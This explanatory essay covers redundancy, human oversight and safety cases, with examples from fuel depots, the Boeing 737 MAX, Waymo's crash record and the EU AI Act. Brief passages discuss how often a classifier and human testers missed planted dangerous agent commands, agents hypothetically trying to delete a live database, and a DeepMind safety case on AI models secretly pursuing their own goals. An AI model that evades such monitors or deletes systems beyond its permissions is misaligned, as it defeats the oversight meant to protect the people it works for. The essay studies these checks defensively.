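- **The response works without whatever has failed.** If a stuck gauge caused the overflow, an alarm from the same gauge does not count. If the pump will not stop, neither does a response that depends on stopping it.
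- **The operator has enough time** to bring the transfer safely to a halt.
- **The person who made the original mistake may not count.** An operator who forgot to stop the pump may also miss the alarm that follows.
- **The company keeps checking that people can do it,** for example by watching them in emergency exercises. Occasional, unplanned site checks earn no credit.

Operators can come to depend on a reminder that was only supposed to help them. If they wait for it before stopping a pump, its failure can cause an overflow, so engineers cannot also count it as protection against overflows.

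The tenfold limit still allows a large error. The table shows what happens if the company installs a shut-off that fails once in 1,000 demands but the operator performs worse than the company assumed.

| Share of alarms the operator misses | An overflow gets through about once in |
|---|---|
| 10%, as assumed | 10,000 years |
| 50% | 2,000 years |
| 86.4%, like Anthropic's testers | 1,160 years |
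| 100% | 1,000 years |

If the operator misses most alarms, overflows are more than eight times as frequent as the company can tolerate, even though every machine works as specified. The multiplication is also valid only if the operator does just as well when the shut-off fails as when it works. Anthropic's testers did worse, rejecting only 5.2% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. At that rate, the operator would add almost no protection, and an overflow would get through about once in 1,055 years.

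A trained operator with a clear alarm and a written procedure should do much better than a tester facing raw commands, so 10% may be reasonable at a well-run depot, but someone has to establish that it is. Chambers (2016), a specialist at the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, notes that companies have made process-safety and control engineers responsible for setting integrity levels, although many plants rely on people for critical tasks. These engineers may know far less about how operators fail than about how valves fail.

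### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, by contrast, does not consider it feasible to calculate how likely a crew is to make a mistake, so aircraft designers do not assign pilots a 10% failure rate. If specialists judge that the crew will recognise a problem and can correct it without excessive workload, designers may assume that the crew will do so. This assumption can lower the severity rating of the failure.

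The 737 MAX's MCAS software could push the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed, consistent with FAA guidance, that pilots would easily notice an unwanted movement, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing therefore rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major".

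Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that could set MCAS off. In a real aircraft, that fault would also trigger airspeed and altitude alerts and make the captain's control column shake, as a warning that the wing was about to lose lift. The crews of the accident flights therefore had to pick out the stabiliser problem from among several others, which the simulator pilots did not have to do. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the simulator assessment and kept the same hazard rating.

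The rating mattered because a major failure was allowed to happen once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single faults did not apply to it. Boeing could therefore let MCAS act on one sensor and still meet the requirements. Indonesia's accident investigators reached this conclusion in their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, which blamed wrong assumptions about pilots and an incomplete review of the alerts.

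The NTSB describes three flights on which a faulty sensor set off MCAS:

- **Lion Air, 28 October 2018.** The crew countered several nose-down movements, noticed the pattern and cut the power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely.
- **Lion Air, the next day, same aircraft.** MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
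- **Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019.** The crew apparently cut the power, but the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The power was apparently back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died.

One of three crews landed safely, so in the terms the NRC uses for nuclear operators, the response was feasible but not reliable.

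Even a rough estimate of pilot error would have revealed the problem. If a sensor fault set off MCAS once in 100,000 hours and pilots failed to recover only one time in ten, the aircraft would crash once in a million hours, which is a thousand times the allowed rate for a catastrophic failure.

The regulator, the FAA, did not catch the mistake. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to assess it properly, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

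Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and also limited what the software can do. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gets too high, and it can no longer push the nose down further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator before the aircraft could carry passengers again. The limits on MCAS's power are as important as the extra sensor, because they make a slow response from pilots less dangerous.

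The rules have changed less. FAA guidance issued after a 2020 law on aircraft certification puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures. Designers must verify that the crew will recognise each warning, and consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. They may not use crew action in place of proper system design. But the guidance still lets designers assume a correct response once specialists are satisfied, and the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a number on crew error. The NTSB had asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions. Without them, the decision to assume a correct response still depends heavily on expert judgement.

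### Failing to act and acting wrongly

Redundancy can prevent a system from missing a danger or from reacting to a false alarm. Designers choose between these by setting how many channels must signal danger before the system acts. A one-out-of-two arrangement acts when either of two channels signals danger, while a two-out-of-two arrangement requires both.

Suppose each channel misses 1% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, and that the channels err independently.

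| Arrangement | Dangers missed, out of 10,000 | False actions in 10,000 harmless situations |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 100 | 100 |
| One out of two | 1 | 199 |
| Two out of two | 199 | 1 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 3 |

One-out-of-two suits a system that can stop with little harm, such as a pump filling a tank. Two-out-of-two is better when acting wrongly is more dangerous than failing to act. The redesigned MCAS works roughly this way, since it acts only while its two sensors agree and pilots can fly without it. Two-out-of-three protects well against both kinds of error but requires paying for a third channel. Failures with a shared cause make all these arrangements perform worse than the table suggests, as the beta factor shows.

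Harmless situations are usually far more common than dangerous ones. If a car meets 10,000 harmless situations for every real emergency, a one-out-of-two system with these error rates would brake needlessly 199 times for each emergency, and drivers would switch it off long before it was needed.

The same problem affects checks on AI agents. If any one of several checkers can block a command, each additional checker catches more dangerous commands but also stops more useful work. Many Claude Code users already bypass permission checks. If stricter checks led more users to do so, those users could end up with less protection.

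### Maintenance, weight and cost

A backup can fail months before anyone needs it. On average, a hidden fault lasts half the time between tests. If a valve fails once in 50 years and engineers test it once a year, it will be broken about 1% of the time. Testing it every month cuts that to about 0.08%. Adding an identical second valve and still testing once a year would leave both valves broken about 0.11% of the time if beta, the share of failures that disable both at once, is 10%. More frequent testing can therefore achieve as much as more equipment, if the tests find every fault and cause no new ones.

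Aircraft designers have to include hidden faults in their calculations. In one FAA example, a catastrophe requires two failures. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the backup has already failed unnoticed, the main part may fail no more than once in a million flight hours. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to frequent inspection, partly because mechanics who do complicated work between flights can introduce faults.

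Extra equipment also has weight, and an aircraft has to carry a backup on every flight even if it never uses it. A heavier aircraft burns more fuel or carries less. In software, the main cost may be complexity. Brooker (2019), an engineer who builds replicated software systems, suggests four tests for whether redundancy will make a system more available:

- The added complexity does not cause more failures than the redundancy prevents.
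- The system can run with some of its parts missing.
- It can reliably tell which parts are healthy.
- It can return to full redundancy afterwards.

Ariane 5 is an extreme example of failing the second test. Once both of its measuring units shut down, the rocket could not keep flying safely.

Designers may still have to add safeguards after meeting the target frequency. British law requires companies to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company may stop only when the cost of the next safeguard is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test dates from a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

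Suppose an overflow that would kill ten people happens once in 10,000 years, and a second shut-off valve would make it ten times rarer. Over 25 years, the valve would prevent an average of 0.0225 deaths. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £45,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a £100,000 valve. Under the British test, the company should probably install it, because a cost of about twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. A £5 million redesign of the site would be grossly disproportionate, because it would cost more than 100 times the benefit.

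No fixed multiple separates these cases, so people can disagree about how the rule applies. But it is designed to favour safety when the two sides are close, which is sensible when the estimated benefit is this uncertain. It also gives companies a reason to look for cheap improvements after they have met their target.

### When more redundancy makes a system less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out three mechanisms from Sagan's article.

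A new component can introduce a common-mode error, a fault that disables the whole system. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that catches fire. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one of its engines, and each engine has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping during a flight and a one-in-100,000 chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. With one engine, about 1,010 flights in a million end in disaster. A second engine cuts this to 21, but a third raises it to 30 and a fourth to 40. In a guard force, a recruit who secretly works for the attackers poses the same kind of risk as the fire.

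**Social shirking.** People make less effort when they believe that somebody else will do the job.

**Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take more risks.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn's reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), showed how much the model's results depend on that assumption. The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective if each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level.

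| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15% each | Minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, protection is best with two guards and disappears with six. In Bunn's versions, protection rises higher. With a 15% reduction, it eventually declines but never collapses, and with a 5% reduction, it stays close to 100% even with 15 guards. Bunn finds a proportional reduction more plausible than Sagan's fixed one because many sites have large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think the guards have become useless.

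Bunn also points out that adding guards can make each guard more effective. A larger force is more likely to stand and fight, because guards who expect to lose may run away. It can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which protects against a traitor. If three attackers arrive, one traitor is a serious problem among five guards but probably not among 20.

In another reply, *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security and recommended an approach based on risk assessment. A single guard usually cannot defeat an attack, so guards are not spare copies of one another. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article, which Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's, had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

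Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltrators made security worse as the force grew, and shirking wasted guards and increased the damage that infiltrators did. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. Because the simulation mostly assumes Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are consistent but not that they describe real guards. Sagan later said that the exchange had shown him and Bunn how little good empirical work existed on insider threats, according to *Insider Threats* (2017), a transcript from CISAC, his research centre at Stanford.

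The best real-world evidence in the debate comes from interviews, cited by Bunn, about US plants that were ordered to increase security after the attacks. The interviews suggest that some plants, in their haste, relied on tired guards working longer hours, lowered their hiring and training standards, and held down pay. A company that hurriedly hires people to review AI decisions could make the same mistakes.

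Sagan's argument is a good reason to check how redundant parts affect one another, but it does not show that redundancy usually backfires. Shirking and overcompensation also occur only in systems that include people. A driver may well pay less attention because the car can brake by itself, but a sensor does not become less sensitive because another one is installed. Designers who add a machine backup to a human check should therefore measure how well the person performs with the backup in place.

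### Learned systems and software agents

These methods work best when engineers can list the ways a part fails and estimate how often each happens. That is harder for AI systems, which learn their behaviour from examples and whose failures depend on what they encounter rather than on wear. A pedestrian detector may work perfectly for months and then fail repeatedly on an unusual road.

Even with conventional software, the FAA accepts that engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, and it applies its probability figures only to hazards that engineers can control statistically. For design mistakes it relies on "development assurance", in which developers write down everything the system must do, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design meets it. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more rigorous this work has to be. Matching rigor to danger suits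 learned systems too, but the procedure is hard to apply because nobody can write a complete description of what a pedestrian looks like.

A complicated system can still fail in only a few ways. The FAA's example is a device that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but it can only give a false alert, give misleading information or stop working. An AI that scores mammograms also has few ways to fail, so engineers can rate each one and design safeguards around it without understanding the model's reasoning. An agent that can run any command on a computer is much harder to analyse, because nobody could list all the ways it might do damage.

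Integrity levels are still useful for judging the checks on such an agent. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands, so it reduced the risk about ninefold. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have reduced it 9.6-fold. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires at least a tenfold reduction. The comparison is loose, because the commands were planted and a SIL also requires rigorous development, but it shows how far these checks are from the reliability engineers expect of a serious safety system.

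Designers can also use this calculation to find cheaper remedies than adding checkers. Suppose a company's agents would try to delete its live database 20 times a year, and the company wants no more than one attempt to succeed in 40 years. If it relies on checks alone, they can miss no more than one attempt in 800. If the company instead gives the database password to only one session in 100, and the attempts are spread evenly across sessions, the number of attempts falls to one every five years. The existing classifier would then miss one about every 45 years. A separate backup that the agents cannot reach, and that staff regularly practise restoring, would also make a successful deletion much less harmful.

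The figure of 20 attempts is the weak point of this example. Few companies would know this number, and it could change with each new model or use. The fuel storage guidance warns of a similar problem at depots, where a change in ordinary operations, such as filling tanks more often, can invalidate an analysis without anyone noticing. A company that relies on such a calculation for its agents would have to count the attempts its safeguards block and recalculate whenever the agents or their work change.

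Average failure rates are even less useful when someone feeds an agent malicious instructions, because an attacker will look for whatever the agent's checks miss. Nuclear security planners deal with this by specifying the size and abilities of the attacking force that a site must be able to defeat, then staging mock attacks. Bunn recommends using the results to decide how many guards a site needs. A company could choose its agents' safeguards the same way, by defining the attacker they must withstand and paying skilled people to play that attacker.

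## Showing that a system is safe without a human check

A person who approves every decision catches some of the machine's mistakes before they do harm. Without that check, a company needs evidence that the machine is safe on its own. Proving that a system meets a target such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours could take too long to be practical.

### What a clean record proves

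Suppose a system completes n trials without failing. It may be reliable, or it may have been lucky. If its chance of failing in each trial is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject is the one for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

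p ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in n trials therefore support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate no higher than about 3/n.

| Target | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340 years of non-stop flying by a thousand aircraft. On a much smaller scale, 250 faultless prescription renewals in Utah would not rule out an error rate of 1.2%.

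The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that somebody notices every failure and that the system stays the same throughout.

### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the rate for American drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

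Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million in July. But that figure assumes no deaths, and Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo cars were involved in two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles. With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 578 million miles.

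Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one in which a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo. The crash still counts toward Waymo's figure because the figure for human drivers also includes deaths regardless of fault.

Proving that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving than proving that they are no worse. RAND estimated that proving a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

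### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing alone could not demonstrate the very low failure rates needed for life-critical software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, showed that running the software and counting failures would take far too long. Engineers can also extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix bugs, but at these rates the estimate depends mostly on the formula they choose.

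Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much confidence a program's failure-free record justifies on its own. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Careful development, a good record for similar programs and mathematical proof all justify more confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence, added to a few thousand hours of testing, could support a claim about a billion hours. A proof, for example, shows that a program meets its specification but doesn't show that the specification is right.

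Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two channels to get the rate for the pair only if the channels fail independently. Suppose they test each channel 30,000 times without a failure, which supports a failure rate of one in 10,000 for each. If the channels are independent, the pair fails once in 100 million uses. With a beta factor of 10%, meaning that 10% of a channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the pair fails about once in 100,000 uses, a thousand times as often.

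To confirm a joint failure rate of one in 100 million directly, engineers would have to test the pair together 300 million times without a joint failure, which is the same impractical test they were trying to avoid.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is stronger. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It bases the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury figures for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people do not report.

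The table compares Waymo's crashes up to June 2026 with the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance. The confidence intervals are based on the crash counts and don't include any error in the human benchmark, so they understate the uncertainty.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
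| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle rear-ending another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

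Rear-end crashes fell the least, probably because a car can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

The best independent check of Waymo's safety record comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Their crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Their rate of injury crashes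 was 81% lower than the human rate, close to Waymo's own figure.

Teoh and colleagues also separated rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's cars drove into the vehicle in front 91% less often than people did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit cars driven by people, although that difference was not statistically significant.

The estimated size of the benefit depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo puts that rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busiest streets, whereas the IIHS figure covers a wider urban area. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers under both methods, so we can be much more confident that there is a benefit than about its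 exact size.

### Whether fatal crashes can yet be judged

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's death rate was higher than that of average American drivers. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or about one per 64 million miles, while average drivers cover about 80 million miles for every death.

Those two figures measure different things, because a crash between two cars that kills one person is one death but counts as a fatal crash for both cars. According to the counts Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers in Waymo's cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. By that measure Waymo did better than people, but two crashes are too few to show whether it is safer.

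At the same rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal. If its cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would be about a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes, and about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The result is encouraging but falls short of 95% confidence, and Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately.

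Philip Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that it would take a billion miles of driving to show that Waymo's cars are safe. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about another three and a half years to reach that total.

Simulation provides some evidence in the meantime. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they covered crashes that people cause, not new kinds that software might cause.

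### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that robotaxis often carry nobody who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of the Waymo cars in the driverless crashes they studied were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes from several companies, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by 82% too. This is a good answer, because empty seats cannot explain that drop.

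Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Both comparisons leave out freeways, which partly answers this objection. But nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the crashes involving human drivers. No mileage data exist to show how much this difference matters.

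Others want a tougher benchmark than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or tired. A New York report compared Waymo's cars with the city's taxi and ride-hail drivers, but the researchers later retracted that analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note in Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* The analysis had concluded that Waymo's cars had 1.5 times the drivers' rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. The question is still fair, but Waymo says no public data would allow a proper comparison with professional drivers.

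Koopman also argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because a new version could be much worse than the old one. Waymo combines data from all its versions to get more precise results, and says it tests each version before release. It could follow Koopman's advice for injuries. Average drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over the miles Waymo drives each week, so a version that was no better than they are could be identified within weeks. Resetting the count for deaths would leave too few miles to tell whether a version was safer.

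Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that Waymo's figures leave out how much its remote workers help. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance follows the industry's best practice, but the audit doesn't show how many crashes the workers prevent. Because the crash record covers cars that had this help, it doesn't show how safe they would be without it.

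### What a safety case adds

No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers combine several in a safety case. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a car can drive in a particular city without unreasonable risk. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, such as the claim that the car can stop if its main computer fails, and gives evidence for each.

Road tests and simulations are good at finding common failures. Design analysis covers rare failures that engineers can foresee, such as the loss of a power supply, because engineers can work out the consequences without waiting for one to happen. Monitoring after release can reveal failures that testing and analysis missed. The UN driving rules combine all three. Manufacturers are also expected to show that their simulations are credible, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the draft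 rules by the law firm Sidley.

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a fact that would overturn the safety argument even if all the evidence were accurate. The tests might not resemble real use, a later update might change the system, or the developer might have missed a hazard. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who ended up under a robotaxi operated by Cruise. Pulling over is usually a safe response to a crash, but the robotaxi did so with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

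Monitoring can reveal a defeater only if it measures the right thing. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, but this dangerous behaviour did not appear in the company's crash figures because no collisions followed. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and said that every car had been running the corrected software since 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining the fix on 6 November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025.

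A safety case can also rest on a human check that nobody has tested. In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no threat model, case study or data to support this premise.

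The reviewers' counterexamples were Knight Capital's trading loss and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Both show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage even when no one is hiding anything. Because they were accidents, they aren't evidence of how well oversight stops deliberate sabotage.

### Shadow running, limited release and withdrawal

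In shadow operation, a system receives real inputs and records what it would do, but nobody acts on its decisions. Its developers compare those decisions with what people did and with what happened afterwards. They can collect thousands of trials this way without putting anyone at risk. The Córdoba breast-screening trial had a similar safeguard, because radiologists also read the scans the AI had cleared.

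Shadow testing works less well when the system's actions would change what happens next. If a shadow program would have braked and the human driver did not, nobody can observe how the car behind would have reacted. Shadow testing also can't show whether people will become careless once they rely on the system.

A limited release tests the system's real effects while few people are exposed to them. Waymo first drives a new type of vehicle with a specialist on board. After removing the specialist in a new city, it carries only employees before opening to the public. Utah similarly plans to withdraw physicians in stages. Early success supports expanding only to similar conditions, since good results on dry roads are weak evidence of how a vehicle will handle floods.

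Before the release, the developer should decide which results would lead it to withdraw the system, because it will be under pressure to explain away bad results later. Suppose it can tolerate one wrong decision in 10,000 and plans to release the system for 20,000 decisions. At that rate, it would expect about two mistakes, and it might commit to withdrawing the system after five.

| True error rate | Mistakes expected | Chance of reaching five |
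|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, as required | 2 | 5% |
| Twice as high | 4 | 37% |
| Five times as high | 10 | 97% |

This trigger would catch a very bad system but would often miss one that was only twice as bad as it should be. A lower limit would catch more bad systems but would also stop more good ones. Triggers also have to be based on events that happen often enough to be counted. Waiting for deaths would be slow and cruel, so a robotaxi company should count near misses, sudden braking and illegal passes of school buses.

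Withdrawal can be partial. According to The New Republic, Waymo temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio after one of its cars ended up on a flooded road, but kept operating in other cities. Passengers in San Antonio could presumably take another taxi, but a hospital that switches off its AI needs enough clinicians who have kept up the skill to take over the work.

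## Who has authority and who is responsible

The case for replacing a human check with machines rests on the assumption that the check supplied only reliability. One way to test this is to ask what anyone would lose if a machine that made no more mistakes than the person took over. No one would lose anything with anti-lock brakes, but many people would object to a program that sentenced criminals, even if it made fewer mistakes than judges do. A judge must therefore contribute something besides accuracy.

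### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop might play.

| Role | What the person contributes |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors and bias, or adapts a decision to the case |
| Resilience | Stops the system or takes over when it breaks down |
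| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the people affected |
| Accountability | Can be liable or take the blame |
| Stand-in | Shows that someone did something, or represents human values |
| Friction | Slows the system down |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that a human would otherwise lose |
| Interface | Helps users deal with the system |

Redundant machines can do much of the corrective and resilience work, and a programmed delay can supply friction. The other roles have little to do with error rates. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers often require a human in the loop without specifying that person's role, although the roles can conflict. For example, a clerk whose job is to move customers along is badly placed to slow the system down, and an employee kept mainly to bear liability may have no power to correct anything.

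Four purposes of human oversight besides reliability come up repeatedly in the law and in the debate over weapons. They differ in when a person has to act.

Some decisions can legitimately be made only by a particular person or body, such as a court, a parliament or a patient having surgery. The Utah doctors who complained that they learned of the prescription pilot only after it had started objected partly to who had made the decision, and a lower error rate would not have answered that objection. People can usually exercise authority in advance. A legislature sets a speed limit and a camera applies it, and a patient who agrees to a defibrillator agrees to its future shocks. This works if the earlier decision settles the later ones. A law that grants asylum to people with a well-founded fear of persecution leaves open most of the question of who qualifies, so a program that applied it would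 be making the decision itself.

**Accountability** mostly comes after something goes wrong, when someone has to explain what happened, pay for it or lose a job over it, even if they weren't operating the system. Nobody approved Knight Capital's 4 million trades, but the Securities and Exchange Commission still fined the firm $12 million for its poor controls. Accountability also depends on someone assigning responsibility in advance and making sure the system keeps records.

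**A hearing** lets the person affected give their side to someone who can change the result. Nobody can provide it in advance, since nobody yet knows who will object or why. If the harm is reversible, as with most loan refusals, a hearing afterwards may be enough. If the decision would deport someone or leave them unable to pay the rent, the hearing should come before it takes effect. Appeals also let officials concentrate on disputed cases. If an agency refuses 100,000 claims a year and 2% of claimants appeal, officials can spend fifty times as long on each appeal as they could if they reviewed every refusal. But people who are ill, frightened or bad with forms may never appeal.

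**Judgement about cases nobody foresaw** is the purpose of oversight closest to reliability, because it means being reliable in situations nobody tested. It is also the hardest to transfer from people to machines. A bystander could have told the Cruise robotaxi not to pull over with a woman underneath it, but no engineer had written that rule, and a review the next day was too late to help her. A machine can call someone if it recognises that a case is unfamiliar and can safely wait, but often it can do neither.

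So the premise is false for many decisions, but that doesn't mean a person must approve each one. Only the last purpose regularly requires a person at the moment of decision, and in emergency braking there is no time even for that.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sensitive decisions in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

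These powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and most of them amount to a veto. The article requires approval before action only when software identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which resembles the independent double reading of mammograms. But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

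The European Commission's *Article 15* says that developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. This redundancy is optional, but Article 14 requires human oversight, so a company cannot satisfy Article 14 by adding a third computer. Article 14 directs oversight especially at risks that persist after the developer has met the other requirements, so the law treats the person as a further layer on top of the machine's own safeguards.

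Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons compliance was harder than expected. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. By that month, the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

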